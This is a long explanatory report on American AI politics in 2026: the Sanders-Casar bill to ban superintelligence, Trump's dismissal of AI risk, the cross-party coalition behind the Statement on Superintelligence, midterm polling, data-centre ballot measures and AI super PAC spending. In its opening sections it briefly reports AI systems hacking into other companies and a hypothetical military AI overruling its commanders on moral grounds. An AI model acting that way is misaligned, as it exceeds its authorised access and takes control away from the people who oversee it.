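On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He wrote the bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* sets out their case, which has three premises:

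1. AI companies admit that they do not fully understand their systems, and systems made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already hacked into other companies.
2. The companies are building stronger systems anyway, although all three once promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind.
3. Losing control of a much stronger system could be catastrophic.

The bill from Sanders and Casar covers any AI that outperforms people across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Work on the most advanced systems would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to release them. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built. Offenders could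 get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some people inside the industry support the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and says "we shouldn't be playing such games."

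The bill's main weakness is that nobody may know when a system has crossed its threshold. A model can beat most people at law exams and programming and still fail at running a shop for a month, so whether it outperforms people "across most domains" depends on which domains one counts. The ability to disempower humanity is even harder to measure, because engineers may discover it only after they have built the system. The pause is meant to avoid this problem by stopping work well below the threshold. But the pause would end once the department had written its rules, and a president who did not believe in the danger could nominate a department head who would write weak rules quickly.

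In December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes the group's director, Phil Aroneanu, who says a halt would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

Lawmakers of both parties had voiced this fear before the Hugging Face break-in. At a House subcommittee meeting in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked experts whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had concluded that the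 action was immoral. That would also be a loss of control over AI, since the system would be overruling its commanders, but giving AI better values, the usual remedy, could make it more likely.

### Too much power in a few hands

Sanders also argues that the wrong people control AI. At Georgetown University in November 2025, he told the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the struggle was over "who controls it and who benefits from it". The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) reports that he accused Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos of wanting more wealth and power, and doubted that they lay awake worrying about working people. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes his objection to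 letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make such far-reaching decisions.

Some of Trump's supporters share this fear of concentrated control. Bannon promised that Americans are "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (Raw Story, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, usually a Trump ally, is making a "populist push" against AI and the billionaires behind it. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

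One objection to taking power from the billionaires is that it usually means giving it to the federal government, which might concentrate control further. When Sanders threatened to nationalise part of the AI industry, the New York Post called the idea "fundamentally tyrannical" in a June editorial. Conservatives who favour small government face the same difficulty. TheBlaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* echoes Sanders's alarm about tech oligarchs but expresses reluctance to call for new regulation, arguing that sweeping interventions usually create more problems than they solve.

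Populists can answer that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That is fair in principle, but few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so a president who misused his power over AI would probably lose few votes for it.

Sanders often combines his two arguments. His office described the superintelligence bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." Both dangers can be real, even though oligarchs who lost control of their machines would lose power along with everyone else. A company could spend years gaining power over its customers and then lose control of the system that gave it that power. Casar warns about both dangers when he describes superintelligence in the hands of "the wrong humans" or "rogue AI."

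### The race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposes a pause. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN in September, as quoted in WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The argument assumes that American rules would slow American companies, that China would not slow down too, and that falling behind China is worse than whatever the rules would prevent.

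Politicians who want to win the AI race with China also fear concentrated control, in this case by the Chinese government. That fear is reasonable, since an authoritarian state with much better AI than anyone else could do a great deal of harm. But winning the race would be worth little if superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it.

Supporters can reply that today's AI is already useful to armies and economies, so a lead matters long before anyone builds superintelligence. That is a reason to keep developing ordinary AI, which a ban limited to superintelligence would allow. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the pause in Sanders's bill than to such a ban.

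Whether China would slow down depends partly on what others offer it. Sanders wants a treaty under which the United States and China both pause, and in September he hoped that Trump would negotiate one with President Xi Jinping when they met the following week. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wants the government's help with international coordination. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

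Competition with China can also be a reason to regulate. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, warned the House subcommittee in April that America could lose its edge if Congress did not deal with the main security concerns. For example, a company would soon lose its lead if thieves copied its best model.

### Trump's position

Trump has opposed most government limits on AI throughout his second term:

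- *Early 2025:* He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.
- *October 2025:* Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", as Transformer reported.
- *March 2026:* The White House published a framework for legislation. It asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Losing control of the machines was not among these aims.
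- *13 September 2026:* The day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump described demands for regulation as "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.
- *14 September:* He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.
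- *22 September:* He told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence".

Trump had announced in the same speech that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He did not seem to know that the term already had a narrower meaning. If the new usage spreads, some people could think a poll question about banning superintelligence is about banning chatbots.

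Johnson offered a milder reading of "hoax", saying Trump meant that, contrary to alarmed news coverage, people will not all be dead in ten years. That is a reasonable belief, since the forecasts of extinction are personal estimates. But Trump also dismissed "all other things bad", and the Hugging Face break-in was both bad and well documented. Trump also grouped people who worry about AI with those who oppose data centres and those who warned about climate change. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes his claim that they will turn out to be working for people who do not have America's interests in mind.

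Trump doesn't quite deny that AI companies can do harm. In the same posts he wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and had tremendous power over the companies, both criminal and regulatory. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. So his answer to who controls AI is that he does. That may reassure people who trust him, but it leaves the country without a safeguard when he is distracted or mistaken, or when a successor takes office.

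Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, agreed with Trump on a podcast that day that there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Sacks, himself an investor, was more accommodating. The Los Angeles Times article *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that he said companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and that he would support them. This leaves the decision to each company, so a cautious company would still be under pressure from rivals that carry on. The voluntary accord on safety checks that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September fits this approach.

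### Republicans who disagree

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks of AI seriously, in the same week that Trump called those risks a hoax, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune went further than such statements by working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic dangers, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons. That example involves people misusing AI that follows their instructions, so a senator can support the bill without believing that AI will escape human control.

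In Utah, the disagreement was over who may regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it unanimously, but in February the White House told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia plans to propose it again.

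### Who decides what gets built nearby

Supporters of local control argue that the people who would live next to a data centre, and might pay for it through their electricity bills, should decide whether a company may build it. Politicians have also taken the argument into national politics. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) names Matt Little, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Minnesota, who supported national bans on data centre construction and on non-disclosure agreements, which can stop officials from telling residents about a project. The construction ban would override towns that wanted a data centre, while the ban on non-disclosure agreements would help every town decide for itself.

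Local control over data centres is a small-scale remedy for concentrated control of AI. It does very little to prevent people from losing control of AI itself, because a company refused by one town can train the same model in another. Trump objects that refusals drive investment away, and complained that Google was building in Finland because permission was "too difficult" to get in the United States. Another objection is that every town may hope the data centre will be built in some other town, though most people who oppose one nearby do not want new ones anywhere.

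In September, Republican leaders in the House offered voters a narrower measure, a bill to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Such a law could satisfy people who object to their electricity bills, but it would give their towns no say over data centres.

State lawmakers make a similar argument about regulating AI itself. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's proposal that states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophes that cross state lines. This division is close to the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that companies would face conflicting rules, such as laws that require them to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect to do so. He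 said small companies would find this hardest and some might withdraw from strict states. His case is strong where rules contradict each other but weaker where they only differ, since a company can usually follow the strictest rule everywhere.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Bannon, Meghan and the evangelical leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific agreement that companies can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and published it with a poll in which 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should build superintelligence yet, if ever.

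Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known signatories. They include:

- the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI
- Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster
- Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser
- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was America's top military officer
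- Prince Harry and Meghan, who campaign on digital safety
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland

More than 50,000 people eventually signed the open letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign one about AI safety.

The signatories gave very different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it." The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, which ordinary chatbots and video feeds could do. The signatories also differed about what they were asking for. The text uses the word "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, insisted that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and only required adequate safety measures. thezvi's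 *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* shows that the preamble was broad enough to include all of them, since it mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction.

People with different reasons can make the same demand to stop something. Suppose a developer wants to build a casino in a small town. The Baptist minister thinks gambling is a sin, a neighbour dreads the traffic, and the owner of the bingo hall fears the competition. All three can sign a petition against the casino without discussing their reasons. If the developer offers to pay for a new road, the neighbour may drop out, but the other two will not.

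Signing is also easier because opposing a superintelligence that nobody has yet built means giving up nothing. Signatories can keep their chatbots and any shares they own in technology companies. The two conditions for lifting the ban leave the hardest questions for later, such as which scientists would have to agree and who would measure public support.

The coalition would probably split over any of four things:

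- *A solution to the control problem.* If scientists showed that a superintelligence would reliably obey its owner, people who fear runaway machines could be satisfied. People who fear oligarchs would be more frightened than before, because the oligarchs would own an obedient superintelligence. Moore, who called building one immoral, might still object.
- *China.* Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Sanders asked for a treaty with Beijing. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and to expel Chinese nationals from the laboratories. A government can't easily do both, since it would be punishing the country whose signature it needs.
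- *Ordinary AI.* Moore wants rapid development of tools that cure diseases. Sanders's bill would pause the most advanced systems, which may include some of those tools.
- *Enforcement.* A ban needs an agency that can inspect companies and punish them, and conservatives like TheBlaze's writer are wary of creating one.

Sanders did not accept Bannon's terms by speaking at the same event. Bannon told the audience of nearly 300, "We're not doomers". Their joint appearance is evidence that anger at the technology companies crosses party lines, but much weaker evidence that the two men could agree on a law. The same organisation arranged the Statement, the Assembly and much of the religious activity, so the coalition depends partly on one sponsor's money and contacts.

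Loss of personal agency gets little attention in any of these arguments. The 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026 include one that people should retain their agency and liberty, but no leading politician has built a campaign around it. One reason may be that politicians have nobody to blame for the loss. A senator can attack an oligarch or a foreign government more easily than voters' own habit of asking chatbots to write their messages.

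### Party differences and trust

Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI, but to different degrees and about different things. Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll published in October, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it important to protect workers and keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

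Trump may account for some of the gap. Hearing him call the danger a hoax gives Republicans a reason to doubt it and Democrats a reason to believe it. But the parties already differed in Quinnipiac's March poll, six months before those posts. A survey experiment could measure his influence by showing the hoax remark to some randomly chosen Republicans and not to others.

In October 2026, about half of Americans trusted neither party on AI, and Democrats led Republicans 26% to 19%. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. If the two results describe the same public, at least 4 in 10 Americans disapprove of Trump's approach but don't trust Democrats more than Republicans on AI.

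There are two likely reasons. Democrats have not settled on a position, and many of their leaders, including Obama and Hillary Clinton, urged the party to treat AI as an urgent danger only late in the campaign. Congress had also done little under either party. Sanders told the Assembly that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel", and Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, told the April meeting that he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense limits.

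### Arguments from smaller countries

American politicians argue as if the choice were between American and Chinese control of AI. To a country that builds neither side's systems, control may seem concentrated even if both have it. A column in Kenya's The Standard, *Pope and US senator's fear of uncontrolled AI justified*, compares AI with nuclear weapons, which the great powers kept for themselves and denied to states they considered lesser. The columnist fears that countries with advanced AI could force weak ones to accept arrangements against their interests, as he thinks countries that supply drones already do.

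On this view, the treaty Sanders wants would be an improvement, because a runaway AI could harm Kenyans as easily as Americans. But if only Washington and Beijing negotiated it, Kenya would have no more say than before. Mary Robinson gave a related reason for signing the Statement. She hopes AI will reduce inequality and advance human rights, but thinks the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity."

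The Kenyan column also warns that AI makes people lazy and that a rogue system might set off nuclear weapons, so it includes all three fears of losing control. It attributes the fear of rogue machines to both Sanders and Pope Leo, although Leo's encyclical says little about such machines. Politicians who quote the pope in support of a ban on superintelligence risk making the same mistake.

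## Whether AI decided votes in the 2026 US midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 253 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, according to Mesa's *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (2026). Three findings about AI's part in that election are hard to reconcile at first sight:

- In CNN's voter poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor.
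- In a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, about 1% named AI as what drove their vote.
- In 41 local ballot contests about data centres, the side against development won 40.

All three can be true, because voters were answering different questions.

CNN's poll had people rate each issue separately, so they could call any number of issues crucial. Corruption got one of the top two ratings from 90% of voters and the cost of living from 89%, compared with 56% for AI and data centres. At least 35% of voters (56 − 10 − 11) must therefore have rated all three issues that highly. This means that more than six in ten of the voters who gave AI one of the top two ratings had at least two other weighty reasons for their vote. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called corruption crucial, over twice the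 share who said so of AI.

Cygnal asked respondents to choose one issue as their priority. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the 1% figure at a Newsweek webinar a week after the election and said that AI was the bottom option. Other pollsters got much the same result as Cygnal, a Republican firm that might want to play down an issue that hurt Republicans. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which under 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which respondents ranked them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

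Asking voters to name their top issue probably understates AI's importance, because some of the anger about data centres is anger about prices. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio contests for the Cincinnati public radio station WVXU, connects them to affordability in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A woman who blames a data centre for her electricity bill could pick the cost of living as her top issue, call AI and data centres a major factor, and vote for a local ban. Asking voters to rate each issue separately probably overstates AI's importance, because "AI and data centres" is one item and she may never have thought about chatbots.

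The many reports that over half of voters cared about AI are also less independent than they look. In 2025, CNN, CBS, ABC, NBC, Fox News and the Associated Press shared one voter poll by the research company SSRS (CBS News, 2025), and SSRS polled for major news organisations again in 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably based on the same poll answers that CNN reported.

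### Forty-one local votes

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 contests in ten states, and Williams (2026) reports its breakdown in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. Of the 27, five were complete bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month pauses in Maine. Some contests were only advisory, such as those in Illinois on whether officials should permit construction.

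Other trackers counted 45 or 47 contests, but they too found only one that went the industry's way.

Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio. Fifteen of those were restrictions that passed, and six were proposals favourable to developers that voters rejected. Cato is slightly wrong to describe all 21 as restrictions that passed. The table uses WVXU's unofficial results.

| What Ohio voters decided | Where | Share against development or for limits |
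|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% |
| Ban those above a power limit (7.5 megawatts in Urbana, 25 elsewhere) | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton, Urbana | 61–80% |
| Make developers who seek tax breaks post a bond, and limit noise | Perry | 87% |
| Require a citywide vote on very large projects | Grove City | 54.6% |
| Set up a review process for "higher-impact development" | Monroe Township, Sprigg | 53–60% |
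| Reject rezoning, an agreement or an ordinance that favoured developers | Ashville, Monroeville, Wilmington (four votes) | 79–87% |

The margins are mostly in line with the polls, where about seven in ten adults opposed a data centre nearby. But the 41 contests are not a representative sample of American towns, since measures often reach the ballot because opponents have already organised and collected signatures. In Joplin, Missouri, there was no vote because opponents collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Some campaigns also shared an origin. Nine Ohio communities approved measures modelled on one statewide proposal by the group Conserve Ohio, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

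Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Voters there rejected, 325 to 105, a charter amendment that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026) notes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the town's existing project, a multibillion-dollar campus built by Applied Digital, and that the mayor disputes that the result was a simple referendum on data centres.

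The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the amendment. The chamber claimed it would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). One councilman feared that Applied Digital would move its site, and its taxes, out of the city. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, told The Straits Times' *US midterms* that with the town's wording on the ballot, "even I would’ve voted no." The wording and the campaign matter in such votes, and a town like Harwood that already expects the tax revenue has something to lose.

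### Did worry about AI help the Democrats?

In CNN's poll, voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democrats by 66% to 31%. Many would have done so anyway, since in March Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI.

In The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, the three-quarters of voters who rated the economy negatively backed Democrats by 40 points, compared with 35 points among those who called AI crucial. Forty-three percent of voters said they were voting to oppose Trump, and 96% of them chose a Democrat. AI isn't needed to explain the Democrats' win, though it could have added to it.

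CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans voted much the same way on data centres in the places that passed restrictions. Many people evidently voted to restrict data centres while also voting for the party that was friendlier to them.

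Some strategists are sure that AI moved votes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who thinks nobody could look at the polling and conclude that AI and data centres weren't a factor. She is more credible because she is criticising her own side's message, but the polling she refers to can't separate the effect of AI from that of party loyalty. Supporters of her view also cite winners who campaigned against data centres, such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. But Democrats won in many places that year, including the Texas Senate race, where Boak and colleagues emphasise inflation in their account of James Talarico's win.

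Candidates' positions on data centres didn't neatly separate winners from losers either. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

As a rough calculation, if one in ten of the 23% who called AI crucial had switched from the Republicans because of it, 2.3% of all voters would have changed sides, and the gap between the parties would have moved by 4.6 points. If all of Cygnal's 1% had switched, and nobody else had, the gap would have moved by 2 points. (More voters than that could have switched, because AI could tip a voter who names something else as her main reason.) Either shift could decide a close race, but neither could by itself have won the Democrats a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

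The simplest way to narrow this down would be to look at how the voters who called AI crucial voted in 2024. If 60% of them backed Democrats then and 66% did in 2026, but Democrats also gained 6 points among everyone else, the issue probably added nothing. People sometimes misremember their past votes, so it would be better to use a panel, in which a pollster interviews the same people before and after they begin to worry about AI.

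Researchers could also use precinct results to compare the change in the Democratic vote near proposed data centres with the change in similar precincts without one. If worry about data centres moved votes between parties, the swing should be larger near the sites. This comparison would miss people who fear AI for reasons unrelated to data centres. A survey experiment could include them by describing two candidates of the same party who differ only on AI and measuring how many voters each position gains or loses.

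### What the money bought

Much of the industry's money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Two political funding networks dominated, and each had one arm supporting Democrats and one supporting Republicans. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

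| Who spent | On what | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores, New York Democratic primary | over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | For Bores, same primary | about $15 million | Bores lost |
| Public First | For Valerie Foushee, Democratic primary | over $1.6 million | Foushee won |
| Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz, Florida Democratic primary | over $300,000 | Moskowitz won, and kept his seat in November |
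| Super PACs linked to Leading the Future | For Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina general election | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

The New York primary was the most expensive race and the least conclusive. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, which backed Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but he came second.

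In the general election both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, where winning doesn't show whether its support helped. Graham's defeat is also poor evidence, because the money arrived in the final weeks, when her seat already looked in danger. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", but Andrews also ran on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, and Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year.

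Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First, concluded that being "pro-data center can't help you". But Stan reports that in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for siding with the industry, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than the rest. The national swing against their party is a simpler explanation for the losses.

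The largest sums came from individuals, who spent mainly on Republicans. Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, and the Brockmans gave $50 million. These totals may include money that went through the super PACs, so they can't simply be added to the $79 million. The Texas results are weak evidence of a defeat for an industry that wants no rules, because Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and in September endorsed Amodei's plan for slowing down.

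### Bills, water and control

The ballot measures were about data centres' use of power, water and land. One Kansas measure is a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the common 25-megawatt limit roughly separates what the public regards as a normal data centre from the enormous campuses that AI companies want. A voter who looks forward to superintelligence could support every one of these limits to keep her bills down, while one who is terrified of it could oppose them because her town is short of tax revenue. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how many voters fear that machines will escape human control.

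These local results are better evidence of concern about concentrated control. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta. Urbana's voters removed their mayor with 73% of the vote. Barry Blankenship, who led the resistance in Trenton, said the results proved that "we can beat money and we can beat big tech". Secrecy was a frequent complaint. In Harwood, residents learned of the Applied Digital project about three weeks before the council approved it.

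In Ohio, every outright ban got at least 76% of the vote, while the measures that gave people a say, through review processes or Grove City's requirement for a citywide vote, got between 53% and 60%. The only defeat in the country was of a review process. This suggests that most of these voters wanted to keep data centres out more than they wanted a new way to have a say in the decision. The comparison is rough, because few places voted on these measures and they also covered other large developments.

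Attitudes to AI itself may have influenced the votes. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres also power satellite navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked fine. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing worries about bills and water as irrational.

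Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates on communications and worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, gave the most direct account of a fear of losing control. He told the webinar that voters were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than about any one thing AI was doing. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI might then take over.

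The voters in Mamo's account seem closer to fearing concentrated control, since they questioned who would benefit from the changes and none of them feared a machine that refuses to switch off. But some of what he heard could equally be a reaction to inflation or a factory closure. The account is also one adviser's summary of conversations with voters, chosen by campaigns rather than at random. Mamo doesn't see it as a mandate for a national ban on data centres, because parts of the country want the development.

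## How public worry becomes policy, or fails to

In July 2026 four Democratic legislators in New Mexico proposed a statewide pause on large new data centres, and colleagues told them the idea was "dead on arrival". By December the four had the support of the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, and of a committee chairman who had been an early backer of the state's biggest project, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes the backlash against data centres as a defining issue of the election season between those dates.

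Public worry can reach the law in at least four ways:

- *Anticipation.* Politicians expect voters to punish them and change position first.
- *Crisis.* An accident or alarming announcement makes an issue urgent, and lawmakers act before attention fades.
- *Local refusal.* Residents stop a project through a council, a zoning board or a ballot, without waiting for a state or federal law.
- *Institutional pressure.* Churches, governors or campaign groups that officials listen to press the case, even if few voters are following it.

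### Politicians who move first

New Mexico is good evidence for anticipation because politicians there cited voters as their reason. Nathan Small, the committee chairman, said he had heard constituents' concerns about electricity prices and water. Haaland added a pause to her platform in September and has promised to issue an executive order on her first day in office.

The incentive weakens after the vote. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four legislators, fears that colleagues will now lose interest, or will use their support for a pause to weaken the rules that follow it. Drafting those rules could take 18 to 24 months.

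Governors can also act by executive order, which is easier to reverse because they can withdraw it alone, while repealing a law takes the legislature too. In June, New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits for large data centres (French 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on the largest ones. By December, a stricter bill was on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban 2026). In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed an 18-month pause because it did not exempt one small town's project.

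Companies can also act before a policy change takes effect. Arizona decided to suspend its tax breaks for data centres for three years, but the state's commerce authority approved 107 applications before the suspension began, according to Attorney General Kris Mayes in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* (Boan, 2026). Democrats now control the whole state government and plan to take up a moratorium in January, which may be too late to affect many of those projects.

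### What a crisis changes

The first AI crisis of 2026 to change minds in Washington was Anthropic's announcement in April of its Mythos model's hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing security risks from AI. Warnings from specialists can alarm officials without pressure from voters, and there is little sign that these officials were following the public, whose expectations of harm in daily life barely changed between March and September.

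The Hugging Face break-in and September's warnings produced less. In mid-September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but that progress might be slow. Two weeks later, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on household electricity costs.

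On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change how the federal government grants permits and require the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of data centres. The vote only opened the bill to amendment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists bills that respond more directly to the break-ins, including two that would let victims sue when AI agents hack them.

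Congress responded faster to a separate scandal, over Nvidia's chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to attach existing export-control bills to the annual defence bill, with the House leaders of both parties in favour of adding chip restrictions. Supporters of AI safety legislation also had drafted text in September, but they had neither a bill that Congress passes every year to attach it to nor agreement between the leaders.

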